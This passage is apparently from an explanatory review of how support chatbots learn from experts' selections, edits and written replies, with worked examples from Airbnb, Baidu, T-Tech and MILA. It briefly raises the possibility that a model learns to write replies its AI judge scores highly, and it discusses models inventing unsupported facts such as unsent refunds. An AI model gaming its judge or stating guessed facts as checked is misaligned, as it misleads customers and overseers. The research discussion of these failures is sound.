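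An expert's wider access can also make her replies worse models for the system to copy. The developers behind *CARE* (2026), a customer service system in commercial use, link human support conversations to their system's own and use them solely as examples of how to phrase things. Human agents express empathy more naturally, but they have different permissions and may be at a different stage of the case. The system's business facts and actions therefore stay as they were, and only the wording changes. This is nearly the reverse of the Airbnb approach, which treats what the agent knew as the most valuable thing to capture. The two could be compatible if a flag separates the new fact from the sentence that contains it, but a bare transcript of the expert's reply doesn't do that. (Whether a model should learn from facts that it can't verify is one of the main concerns of people who want experts'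 replies checked.)

### Was it the customer or the tool?

Several things changed at once when Airbnb moved from offline to live annotation. The agents used a purpose-built interface instead of spreadsheets, worked on real conversations instead of a mixture of real and simulated ones, and labelled cases they were handling. Any of these changes could have improved the labels.

The test data is another problem. Zhao and colleagues trained on the earlier 90% of the data and tested on the latest 10%, and they scored every model in the table on a test set from the live workflow, so a document counted as relevant if an agent using the new tool had said so. The models trained on live labels had learned from the same agents, who used the same interface and much the same idea of relevance, while the offline-trained models had learned from different labels. That could produce a gap in scores even if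 the offline labels were equally good. Testing on live conversations is defensible because the system has to handle them, but a fairer comparison would score both sets of models on cases that a separate group of experts had labelled.

Airbnb's experiment on the timing of labels helps to separate these explanations because everyone in it used the new tool. Agreement on knowledge relevance was about 0.95 whether the agents labelled immediately or later, compared with 0.436 with the old tools. So most of the improvement can't have come from labelling while a customer waits. It could have come from the interface or from the agents having handled the cases themselves. The pilot can't distinguish between these two explanations because it had no group of outsiders using the new tool.

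The results for preferences are more puzzling. In the timing experiment, agreement was about 0.67 for both immediate and delayed labels. That is much closer to the offline workflow's 0.635 than to the 0.832 reported for the live one, although the tool was the same. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference, and until someone does, the 0.832 is weak evidence that live work makes people's preferences more reliable.

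Missing knowledge was the exception. Agreement was higher for immediate flags than for delayed ones, though the size of the difference depended on who was checking. It rose from 70.3% to 76.8% when human reviewers checked, and from 57.6% to 76.1% when the language model did. An agent who has just searched three systems for an answer can easily list them, but an hour later she may well have forgotten one.

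Annotating also takes experts' time. The median times for the four kinds of annotation add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day at 11 cases. The averages were higher because some cases took far longer. Even with the extremes trimmed, they add up to ten minutes per case, or nearly two hours a day. Zhao and colleagues still report that the annotating agents were about as productive as their coworkers, which may have been possible because customers on this channel could wait for hours. They warn that agents might tire of annotating over a longer period, which the pilot was too short to test.

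### Diamante, and how often a click is enough

An earlier project at the Chinese company Baidu got good results from the same kind of choices without any customers. *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes Diamante, a dataset of casual Chinese conversations and a method for training on it. The annotators were recruited from an outside company and had passed an admission test. Their work required no specialist knowledge, and nobody was waiting for their replies. Lu and colleagues saw an advantage in using recruits, because chatbots that learn from the public also have to cope with trolls.

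Each annotator wrote an opening line, such as a question about a cat that was shedding hair. PLATO-XL, a model with 11 billion parameters, then drafted seven candidate replies. The annotator could select or edit one of these or write a new reply, and the conversation continued like this for at least seven rounds. The dataset had 6,838 conversations and 98,115 messages.

The annotators' choices trained the model in two ways at once. For a conversation $c$, let $r_H$ be the annotator's final reply. Let $s_H$, $s_M$ and $s_R$ be the scores that the model gives to that reply, to one of the drafted candidates and to a random reply from elsewhere in the dataset. Training reduces

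$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(r_H \mid c) - \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\log\sigma(s_H - s_M) + \log\sigma(s_H - s_R) + \log\sigma(s_M - s_R)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the annotator's reply. The terms in brackets teach the model to rank that reply above the candidate, and both above the random reply. If two replies have equal scores, their term contributes a penalty of 0.69 before the division by three, and if the better one leads by 2 points, the penalty drops to 0.13. After training, the model drafts several replies to each message and sends the one that it scores highest.

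This method assumes that the annotator's final reply is better than every candidate on the screen, including ones the annotator may not have read closely. The assumption seems to have worked for chit-chat. Lu and colleagues had the model rank each annotator's reply against the seven candidates for the same message, and it ranked the annotator's reply first 54.4% of the time. A version trained with only the supervised term, which ranked replies by the probability it assigned them, did so 11.2% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random.

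Crowdworkers rated the results from 0 to 2. On 100 conversations from the test set, PLATO-XL's score for engagingness rose from 1.56 to 1.93 after the training, while the annotators' own replies scored 1.83. When each model talked to itself, the original scored 1.24, the version with only the supervised term 1.60 and the full version 1.86, so the examples and the ranking both helped. In-house specialists also chatted with the system about 20 topics, and it scored 1.90, against 1.25 for the best of four commercial chatbots. The raters agreed only moderately, and an engaging reply may still be wrong about something like a refund. But the experiment shows that choices between candidates can be very useful training data even when the people choosing aren't serving real customers.

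The annotators had seven candidates to choose from but selected one unchanged for only 18% of messages. They edited a candidate for 41% and wrote their own reply for the other 41%. If Lu and colleagues had only let the annotators select a candidate, most of the replies in the supervised term would have been ones the annotators considered inadequate, and the dataset would have contained no examples of what they wanted instead.

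The 18% comes from a 2021 model and annotators whose job was to make conversations lively, so it's a poor guide to how often support agents would accept a current model's drafts. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea, although its categories are different. It examined 94,209 messages from counsellors at a crisis hotline in India, who could ask an AI assistant for a draft and then send, edit or discard it. They substantially edited 27,778 of the drafts, or 29.5%. The remaining 70.5% includes both drafts they rejected and drafts they sent almost unchanged, so it isn't an acceptance rate. The study reports no training on these choices, which only filtered what clients read.

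The edits still had a clear pattern. Counsellors removed a question in 55% of the edited messages, often to let the client lead the conversation, and cut an expression of empathy in about a third. If every draft ends with a question, a counsellor who can only choose between drafts cannot tell the developers to leave the question out.

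## The view that an expert's reply must be checked before it is learned from

An expert might give a customer the best possible answer by checking the payments ledger and telling her that the refund for her returned boots was sent that morning. The drafting system can't open that ledger, so a model trained on the reply can learn only to tell people who ask about returned boots that their refund is on its way. It may then say this to a customer whose boots are still in transit and whose refund hasn't been sent.

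People who want replies checked before training worry more about experts whose correct replies rely on information the model can't access than about experts who make mistakes.

### Copying someone who can see more

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how badly copying a better-informed expert can go. An agent faces four doors. The first has a code lock and a prize of 1 behind it. One of the other three, picked at random each round, hides a prize of 2, and the remaining two each carry a penalty of 2. The agent can learn the code by trial and error, so its best plan is to open the first door every time. An expert who knows where the prize of 2 is will open that door instead. An agent that copies the expert without knowing where the prize is learns to ignore the lock and pick one of the other three doors at random, which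 earns it an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, per round.

Weihs and colleagues prove that a perfect copy averages the expert's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the student:

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{expert}}(s) \mid o\big]$$

Here $s$ is the full situation, which the expert sees, and $o$ is the part that the student sees. Suppose the ledger shows a payment in six out of ten conversations like the one about the boots. The expert says "sent" when it does and "by 17 March" when it doesn't, so she is always right. The student can't see the ledger, so it learns to say "sent" 60% of the time whatever the ledger shows. It therefore wrongly tells 24% of customers (0.6 × 0.4) that their money has been sent, and collecting more of the expert's replies won't lower that figure.

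The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes the same problem in terms of confidence. A model that copies a better-informed person in effect guesses the missing fact and states it as confidently as if it had looked it up. It also asks too few questions, because the person it copies rarely needed to ask. The failure is easy to miss because a reply based on a guess reads just like one based on the ledger.

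The guess can also mislead the model later in the same conversation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and which holds a frog. In the expert's records, the opened box always holds the prize. A model trained on those records picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. The correct probability is still 50%. Similarly, if a model has written "We sent your refund this morning" and the customer writes back, it may treat its earlier sentence as proof of payment and tell her to call her bank. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is for the model not to treat its own actions as evidence about the world, but that requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert's choices.

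Language models show at least part of this pattern. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied how many of the training examples contained facts that were new to the model. The model learned those examples more slowly than familiar ones, and the more of them it learned, the more it hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as fact. According to The Decoder, Schulman has similarly argued that training a model on a correct answer it doesn't know teaches it to make answers up.

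Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied a newer method in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as the correct answer. Before training, a model with 8 billion parameters got 31% of science questions right but claimed 90% confidence on average. After one version of this training, it got 49% right and claimed 97% confidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the student picks up the teacher's certainty without the teacher's evidence. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank for both models they trained. The better-informed teacher doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence, though it didn't eliminate it.

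A model can still learn from someone who knows more. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) lists several methods that do this with language-model agents, but notes that showing the teacher the answer doesn't always help the student. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review such methods in mathematics and warn that if the teacher's extra information is too revealing, the student memorises shortcuts that it can't use later. To address this, Weihs and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher only where the student could have made the same choice from what it sees, and learn by trial and error everywhere else.

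Stoianov and colleagues do something similar at T-Tech, but they sort individual claims instead of whole situations. One reply can easily contain a fact from the published rules and another from a record that only operators can open.

### What T-Tech found in its operators' replies

The study covered support for T-Tech's referral programme, which pays customers a bonus for bringing in friends. Stoianov and colleagues built Walker, a verification program that runs on the language model GPT-5.2. Walker splits an operator's old reply into single factual claims and looks for each one in the company's documents and the customer records the support system can open. It also checks whether any questions the operator asked were justified.

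Walker found full support for 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in 2,760 replies. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question, so developers who discarded the rest would have lost nearly half of the replies.

Roughly 2,190 claims lacked full support. About 1,130 of these depended on customer records that were missing, incomplete or ambiguous. Another 580 needed a general rule that the documents didn't contain, and about 480 concerned procedure, such as whether the company would reconsider a decision. Manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected, though nobody measured the rate across the full set.

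These figures depend on Walker, which the developers tuned to flag too much rather than too little. In a test on 100 examples, it caught 90% of the unsupported claims, but about a third of its flags were false alarms. If it performed equally well on the full set, the real share of unsupported claims would be about 18.5% instead of 25.2%, which is still high for data a model learns from.

People then decided what to do about the gaps. In one case, Walker found no source for a claim that statuses update within 96 hours, and an editor added the rule to the documents. For other gaps, developers extended the system's access to customer records. The editing took about five days and the work on access about a week.

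To make the replies safe to copy, Stoianov and colleagues had a language model remove unsupported claims and rewrite the replies in the operators' style. Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned on the results, met the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases. The same model did so in 80.4% when they fine-tuned it on the outputs of a teacher model, GPT-5.5. The teacher used the same tools and documents as the student, and the developers removed any answers that an AI judge flagged.

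In the boots case, the rewriting would remove the statement that the refund had been sent. If the shop's rules say that bank transfers take two days, the new reply might read "Refunds reach your bank within two days of being sent." That's true, but it doesn't tell the customer whether hers has been sent. Stoianov and colleagues didn't assess whether the rewritten replies were still useful, so poor rewriting may explain some of the low score. They also paired each rewritten reply with a search for evidence that had originally led to a different answer, whereas each of the teacher's answers was paired with the search that led to it.

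### A reward for supported claims

The developers then used operators' replies to score the model's own answers instead of giving it the replies to copy. The model wrote eight answers to each old conversation. Training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average for its group and less likely if it scored below. The operators' replies did therefore train the model, but only through the score, which had this core:

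$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

Here $p$ is the share of claims in the model's answer that are backed by evidence the model retrieved in that conversation, and $c$ is the share of the operator's verified claims that the answer covers, reduced if the answer misses what the customer wanted. An AI judge estimates both. The model gains nothing by repeating an operator's unverified claim, and $p$ falls if the evidence the model retrieved doesn't support the claim.

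An earlier version of the reward used the harmonic mean of $p$ and $c$, which is $2pc/(p+c)$. Three cases show the difference.

| Answer | $p$ | $c$ | Earlier core | Final core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported, but covers none of the operator's verified claims | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Mostly supported and half complete | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.585 |
| Complete, but 40% of its claims lack support | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

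Under the final core, an answer in which two claims out of five lack support still beats a careful but incomplete one. The margin is only 0.015, though, compared with 0.107 under the earlier core. A supported answer that misses the operator's points also earns something instead of nothing. Switching cores cut the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%. (This rate is the share of text answers that an AI judge flagged for an unsupported claim, a distortion of the evidence or a broken rule.)

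The core can't tell when a well-supported statement is the wrong thing to say. The system may be able to see the bonus of the customer who sent an invitation, for instance, but it mustn't reveal the amount to the invited friend. Professional support-quality assessors reviewed 674 of the system's answers, and the developers turned their comments into 14 checks. They kept the ten that an earlier version of the model failed clearly more often than operators did. These cover things like skipped lookups, misleading explanations of delays and breaches of privacy. Violations produce a severity $v$ between 0 and 1, and the score is multiplied by

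$$0.4 + 0.6(1 - v)$$

If the complete but poorly supported answer in the table also revealed a restricted bonus, $v$ would be at least 0.5 and the answer's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.42 or less. Missing the customer's request also raises $v$, and malformed or very long outputs receive separate penalties.

The developers also had to add a small reward for looking things up, because earlier versions of the model had nearly stopped consulting the documents. Giving this reward a weight of 0.2 lowered the hallucination rate from 32.5% to 26.7%. Doubling the weight raised the rate again, to 30.7%, possibly because the model could then reach the maximum score with weaker answers.

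Using the earlier core, the developers trained one model to cover all the operators' claims and another to cover only the verified ones. Verification lowered the hallucination rate from 39.1% to 32.5%, and the two models gave text answers equally often. But verification also lowered the share of cases in which the model met the customer's need, from 72.6% to 68.3%.

Checking the model's own claims made a much bigger difference. When the developers rewarded coverage alone, the judge flagged 76.7% of answers, even though every operator claim the model was aiming for had passed verification. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models hallucinate because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Rewarding coverage alone has this effect because wrong guesses aren't penalized.

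### The results, in testing and with customers

Stoianov and colleagues tested the final model on 500 old conversations that the previous bot had passed to an operator. They then ran a nine-day trial that randomly split 19,118 customers between five systems. The table compares the model trained with the claim-level reward to the one fine-tuned on the teacher's work.

| Measure | Fine-tuned on teacher | Claim-level reward |
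|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, old conversations | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Replied with a text answer, old conversations | 60.2% | 88.9% |
| Met the customer's need, old conversations | 80.4% | 71.5% |
| Closed without an operator, live trial | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Critical errors, live trial | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The final model answered far more often and made fewer unsupported statements, but it was worse at giving customers what they had asked for. The developers never fine-tuned a model on the operators' raw replies, so neither column shows the effect of copying those replies unchecked. The closest comparison in the study is the test of all claims against verified claims.

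GPT-5.5 supplied the training scores and also judged the old conversations, so the model might have learned to write replies that GPT-5.5 scores highly. But three other AI judges ranked the two models in the same order. Human assessors identified the critical errors by reviewing 800 live conversations per model without knowing which system had written the replies. They also found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 0.6% of the final model's, which is probably the best evidence that the reward worked as intended.

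A separate eight-day experiment compared the final model with T-Tech's old bot, which followed a fixed tree of questions and prewritten answers. The share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operators spent 30.4% less time per customer. These gains can't all be attributed to the reward, because the new system also included new documents and tools. In the nine-day trial, GPT-5.5, which T-Tech had not trained, closed 85.2% of conversations. Training gave the company a similar level of automation from a model it could run itself.

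A conversation can also close because the customer gave up. But the share of customers who got in touch again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, so the extra closures probably weren't mostly people giving up. Average satisfaction fell from 4.45 to 4.38, which could be chance. After launch, reviewers found an error, critical or not, in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations. T-Tech's own developers ran all these tests, and its assessors judged the quality. The tests covered one kind of request and a system that can look things up but can't act on an account.

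The developers also trained a variant to match templates of operators' answers. An AI judge preferred its style in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. With real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations and cut operator time by 11.0%, compared with 84.4% and 28.6% for the final model. Style may not account for the whole difference, because this variant still used the harmonic mean and an older penalty. Still, a company that chose the model that sounded more like its operators would have picked the worse one.

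### What is left for the experts to do

Someone who favours learning from experts' live choices could accept all of this and point out that T-Tech still relied on experts throughout. It no longer used their replies as scripts, but it needed their knowledge to decide what the system should say. Operators' replies showed which facts the system was missing. Editors and the teams responsible for each product wrote the missing rules, and assessors' complaints became penalties. Before the live trials, specialists read sample answers from the leading candidates and helped choose which ones to test.

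Experts at work could also identify the sources of their facts better than Walker does. An operator who has just looked up a fact in the ledger knows where it came from, whereas Walker has to reconstruct the source from old text and sometimes misses evidence. Airbnb's interface already prompts agents to record what knowledge was missing. If they also named a source for each new fact, a filter like Airbnb's could check the facts as well as the labels.

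Checking replies against documents also has a weakness, because the documents may be wrong. Suppose the shop cut its refund time from 14 days to 10 last week and nobody updated the rules. The expert heard about the change in a meeting and writes "within 10 days". Walker would mark her claim as unsupported, and the reward would favour a model that still gives 14 days. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may be incorrect or incomplete. If the shop keeps paying an editor to read Walker's reports, the editor would at least see the expert's claim and could find out which number is right.

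## What a policy can learn from a choice, an edit or a written reply

How much the next model can learn from the shop's records depends on whether the expert chose a candidate reply, edited one or wrote her own, even if the shop has checked every reply against the rules and the payments ledger.

### A selection compares the candidates on the screen

A common way to learn from selections is the softmax choice model. It gives each candidate reply a score $s_i$ and assumes that the expert picks candidate $i$ with probability

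$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the shop's scoring model gives the £20 overpromise a score of 2, the correct reply 1 and the vague reply 0, and the expert picks the correct reply. To make that pick more probable, training pushes the correct reply's score up in proportion to 1 minus its predicted probability, and pushes each other reply's score down in proportion to that reply's predicted probability.

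| Candidate | Score | Predicted probability | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpromise | 2 | 0.665 | −0.665 |
| Correct reply | 1 | 0.245 | +0.755 |
| Vague reply | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 |

If training applied these pushes in full, the probability of the correct reply would rise from about 25% to 55%, though real training takes much smaller steps. The overpromise falls the most because the model gave it the highest probability of any wrong reply. If the model had already given the correct reply a probability of 0.95, the same selection would have raised its score by only 0.05. An expert who keeps approving replies that already have a high probability therefore teaches the model very little.

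If developers split the selection into two preference pairs instead, the push is −0.731 on the overpromise, +1 on the correct reply and −0.269 on the vague reply. The push against the vague reply is three times as strong as before, because its pair leaves out the overpromise, which the model had predicted would be chosen.

A choice among three candidates carries at most 1.58 bits of information ($\log_2 3$) on average, and only if the model assigns all three equal probability. With the probabilities in the table, the average is 1.20 bits. A 14-word reply would carry 14 bits even if the model's predictions left only two equally likely options for each word.

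The shop can also learn only the differences between scores from selections. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same selection probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so the shop can't tell whether the expert saw three good replies or three bad ones.

Near-duplicates cause another problem. If the system drafts the correct reply twice in slightly different words, the expert has to pick one more or less at random, and training lowers the score of the other. With enough records these errors should cancel out, but developers can avoid them by removing near-duplicates before the expert sees them.

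### Where the candidate was on the screen

An expert with a long queue may read the first candidate, find it acceptable and send it without looking at the rest. Her choice then partly reflects their order. Developers can model this by adding a bonus to the score of whichever candidate is in the favoured position.

Suppose the shop shows two candidates side by side, the correct reply is worth 1 point more than the vague one, and being on the left is worth another point. Without the position effect, the expert would pick the correct reply 73% of the time. With it, she picks the correct reply 88% of the time when it's on the left and 50% when it's on the right.

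If the system always puts its top-ranked reply on the left, the developers can't tell whether experts choose it for its position or its quality. Training on those choices makes the model more confident in its ranking, whether or not the ranking is right, and the next version puts the same sort of reply on the left.

The usual remedy is to shuffle the candidates, as Airbnb's interface did. In the example, the expert would then pick the correct reply 69% of the time on average. The model would slightly underestimate how much better that reply is, but it would no longer learn to score a reply higher just because the previous model did. If the developers also record each candidate's position, they can estimate the bonus and allow for it in training. Shuffling takes the expert some extra time, because she can no longer expect to find the best candidate first.

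### What the candidates leave out

An expert can only select a good reply if the system has drafted one. Suppose each candidate has a 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three is acceptable is

$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$$

In the other 34.3% of turns, the expert has to edit a candidate or write her own reply. With seven candidates, she could choose one unedited in up to about 92% of turns, but she would have more to read.

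Independence is a generous assumption, because candidates from one model tend to share its gaps. If the model can't open the payments ledger, all three candidates will leave out the bank transfer. Suppose half of the shop's questions are easy, with a 50% chance that any one candidate is acceptable, and the other half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but three candidates now include an acceptable one in only 57.3% of turns. (The annotators in Baidu's Diamante project selected one of seven candidates unchanged for only 18% of messages.)

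In the same example, keeping only the selections skews the training data toward easy questions. Experts find an acceptable candidate for 87.5% of the easy questions and 27.1% of the hard ones, so hard questions make up half of the conversations but only 24% of the training data. The model is trained mostly on questions it could already answer, and its acceptance rate on the logged selections would look excellent.

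One remedy is to treat "write my own reply" as a fourth option with its own score. If that score is 1 and the candidates still score 2, 1 and 0, the model gives a 19.7% probability that the expert will write a reply. When she does, the three candidates' scores get pushes of −0.534, −0.197 and −0.072. Selecting one of the candidates could never lower all three scores. The fourth option also gives the scores a fixed point of comparison, because selecting a candidate now means that the expert preferred it to writing her own reply. But her willingness to write changes with the length of the queue. When the queue is long, she may accept a reply that she would otherwise have rewritten, and a model that ignores her workload will overestimate that reply's quality.

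### Learning to choose in the MILA chatbot

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of how well a policy could learn to choose between candidate replies by itself. The bot was the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) entry for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition to build a bot that could chat aloud with the public. The bot had 22 response models, which ranged from hand-written templates to neural networks trained on Reddit comments. Answers to a few questions, such as what the bot was called, took priority. For everything else, a selection policy picked one of the candidates, and nobody approved its choice before the user heard it.

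Crowdworkers read the end of a logged conversation and scored four candidate replies from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). Their 199,678 scores were used to train the selection policy offline, but not the models that wrote the replies.

Scoring every candidate reply can give a policy much more information than picking the best one. A worker can mark all four replies as bad, and four scores on a five-point scale can carry up to 9.3 bits, against 2 bits for a choice among four. But Serban and colleagues found that workers often overrated generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when a bot keeps repeating them. They changed every 5 to a 4 for the four response models that produced most of these replies.

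They then compared five ways of training the policy:

- **Supervised learning** trained a network to predict the crowdworkers' scores. The policy sent the candidate with the highest predicted score. The other four methods started from this network.
- **Supervised learning with a learned reward** adjusted the network towards a prediction of the score from 1 to 5 that users could give after a conversation.
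- **REINFORCE** trained the policy on the users' actual scores, and treated a reply as worth nothing if the user reacted negatively to it.
- **REINFORCE with a learned reward** used the predicted user scores instead.
- **Q-learning** trained the policy in simulated conversations assembled from the logs. The network's predictions of the crowdworkers' scores provided a reward between −2 and +2 for each reply.

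The two methods with a learned reward had a weak training signal. The reward model was trained on 4,340 conversations, and its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with users' real scores. A user might, for example, give a low score because of repeated speech recognition errors, regardless of what the policy had chosen.

REINFORCE had to learn from replies that an older policy had picked. To correct for this, it multiplied each update by

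$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)}$$

where $a$ is the reply and $h$ is the conversation so far. If the old policy had a 20% chance of sending a reply and the new one has a 40% chance, the record counts double. A shop that learns from replies its old system sent could use the same correction. It can't recover anything about replies that the old policy never sent, though.

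The table compares the five policies with a simple rule that used a question-answering service when it had an answer and a template chatbot named Alicebot when it didn't. The crowdworkers' column gives the average score of the replies each policy picked in offline testing. The other columns give average scores from users in three live trials.

| Policy | Crowdworkers | Users, trial 1 | Users, trial 2 | Users, trial 3 |
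|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 2.25 | 2.86 | – | – |
| Supervised | 2.63 | 2.80 | – | – |
| Supervised, learned reward | – | 2.74 | – | – |
| REINFORCE | 2.61 | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| REINFORCE, learned reward | – | 2.84 | – | – |
| Q-learning | 2.64 | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |

The supervised policy easily beat the simple rule with crowdworkers but not with users. With about 200 users per policy, the first trial could have missed a small improvement. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that choosing the best reply at each turn will produce the best conversation. An expert who approves replies one at a time gives much the same kind of label as the crowdworkers, so her choices could have the same limitation.

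Serban and colleagues emphasise Q-learning's score of 3.15, which was significantly higher than any other in the first trial. But Q-learning came second in the next trial and led by only 0.03 in the last, and neither difference was statistically significant. Q-learning and REINFORCE both average about 3.0 across the three trials when weighted by the approximate number of ratings. However, REINFORCE strongly preferred Alicebot's safe, generic replies, while Q-learning took more risks by choosing facts and newspaper comments.

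The data from these trials also has a gap, like a log of selections. Some users left without giving a score, and Serban and colleagues excluded their conversations from both the training and the results. They suspect that many of these users were dissatisfied. If so, the data left out many of the failures that would have been most useful for training the policy.

The candidate replies also limited the policy. In offline testing, crowdworkers had rated about 46% of the supervised policy's picks as poor or very poor. Some were bad choices, but in other cases the policy probably had nothing better to choose. A person allowed to edit could have improved the reply in either case.

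### An edit can train a policy in three ways

In the boots example, the expert changes the draft "We will refund you today and add £20 for the inconvenience" to "We will refund you by 17 March." Supervised fine-tuning then raises $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$, the log-probability that the policy produces the edited text $y'$ given the conversation $x$.

A popular form of preference learning, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the draft as well and needs no separate reward model. It increases

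$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how much each change in the policy counts. This is the softmax choice model with two candidates. A reply's score is how much more likely the policy has become to write it.

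At the start both scores are 0, so the predicted probability that the expert prefers her edit is 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and training doubles the policy's probability of writing the edited text and halves its probability of writing the draft. The predicted preference rises to 80%, and the push on the difference between the scores falls from 0.5 to 0.2. DPO therefore pushes less as the predicted preference for the edit rises, even if the policy is still fairly unlikely to write the edited text.

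To penalize replies that need more editing, developers train a model to predict how much an expert would change any given reply, then use reinforcement learning to keep the predicted amount of editing low. This can teach the policy about replies that no expert has seen, if the model's predictions are accurate for them.

### When each method works

Misra and colleagues worked out mathematically when each method should succeed. In their setting, a policy is trained on a fixed set of edited replies to need as little editing as possible without moving too far from the model that wrote the drafts. Their ideal policy, $\pi_\star$, best balances these two goals.

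They make two assumptions about the person editing. One is a balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the person changes $y$ into $y'$. If the ideal policy is four times as likely to write "by 17 March" as "soon", the person must be four times as likely to change "soon" to "by 17 March" as to do the reverse. DPO can therefore treat the edited text as preferred to the draft.

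The other assumption is that the expert has some minimum chance, $\gamma$, of turning any draft into the best reply. This rules out an expert who approves every draft, because she would never turn a bad one into a good one. It also rules out an expert who doesn't know the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning depends heavily on $\gamma$. Suppose half of the shop's drafts are already correct and the ideal policy always writes the correct reply. If experts fix 80% of the bad drafts, 10% of the edited texts are still wrong. If they fix only 20%, then 40% are still wrong. A policy trained to copy the edited texts will reproduce those errors, and adding more records of the same kind won't remove them. Misra and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough data, supervised fine-tuning comes close to the ideal policy except for an error that depends on how far the drafts were from ideal and how much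 of that distance the edits might leave.

DPO doesn't have this leftover error in their analysis, because each edit has to improve the draft but needn't be perfect. DPO does need coverage, though. If the drafts never include a promise of £20, no pair will train the policy to avoid one. DPO needs more records when coverage is worse.

Learning from the amount of editing doesn't rely on either assumption about the person. It works best when the amount of editing follows a simple pattern and good replies aren't too rare among the drafts. If the ideal policy always writes one particular reply, and that reply makes up 5% of the drafts instead of 50%, the part of the data requirement that depends on rarity grows tenfold. Misra and colleagues didn't test the version they analysed, because it uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the amount of editing that is generally impractical to compute.

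They tested the other methods on writing emails and summaries. A language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited drafts from a smaller model to fit hidden preferences, such as "bullet points" or "brief". A strong user applied all the relevant preferences in each edit, and a weak user applied only some. Here the edits were used to train the policies, on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. The strong user then edited 200 new replies from each policy. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to the reply's length, so lower is better.

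| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Both objectives together | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Switching between policies | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

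On summaries, supervised fine-tuning matched the theory's prediction. Training on the strong user's edits cut editing by over 40%, while training on the weak user's edits hardly reduced it. With the weak user's edits, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on both tasks, but with the strong user's edits on summaries, it did worse than no training. Policies trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, a kind of failure the theory doesn't cover, and the researchers had to trim the repetition before scoring.

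The switching method trained several policies and chose between them as the edits came in. It favoured the policy that had needed the least editing so far, but gave extra weight to policies it had rarely tried. It wasn't the best method in any column, but it trailed the best by at most 0.159, compared with 0.870 for DPO and 0.577 for supervised fine-tuning. Training one policy on both objectives did almost as well on this measure, with a largest gap of 0.161.

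The general pattern held when a different language model played the user in testing, but nobody has repeated the experiment with people. Both simulated users edited the text towards a fixed set of preferences, whereas a support agent might shorten one reply because her shift is ending and lengthen the next because the customer is upset. Until someone tests these methods on such edits, a shop would do better to train policies in several ways and compare them than to choose one based on the theory.

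### The expert's own words as the target

A written reply trains the policy by supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method. A language model picks each word (strictly, each piece of a word) with the same softmax formula, but the candidates are its whole vocabulary. The push on the score of the expert's next word is 1 minus the probability the model gave that word, so a probability of 0.9 produces a push of 0.1, and a probability of 0.05 produces a push of 0.95.

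So the policy learns most from the words to which it gave the lowest probability. In "We sent your refund this morning", it probably gave "your refund" a high probability and "sent" a low one. The largest update then comes from "sent", the word that reports what the expert found in the ledger, which the system can't check. That makes a written reply the most informative record and also the one that most needs checking.

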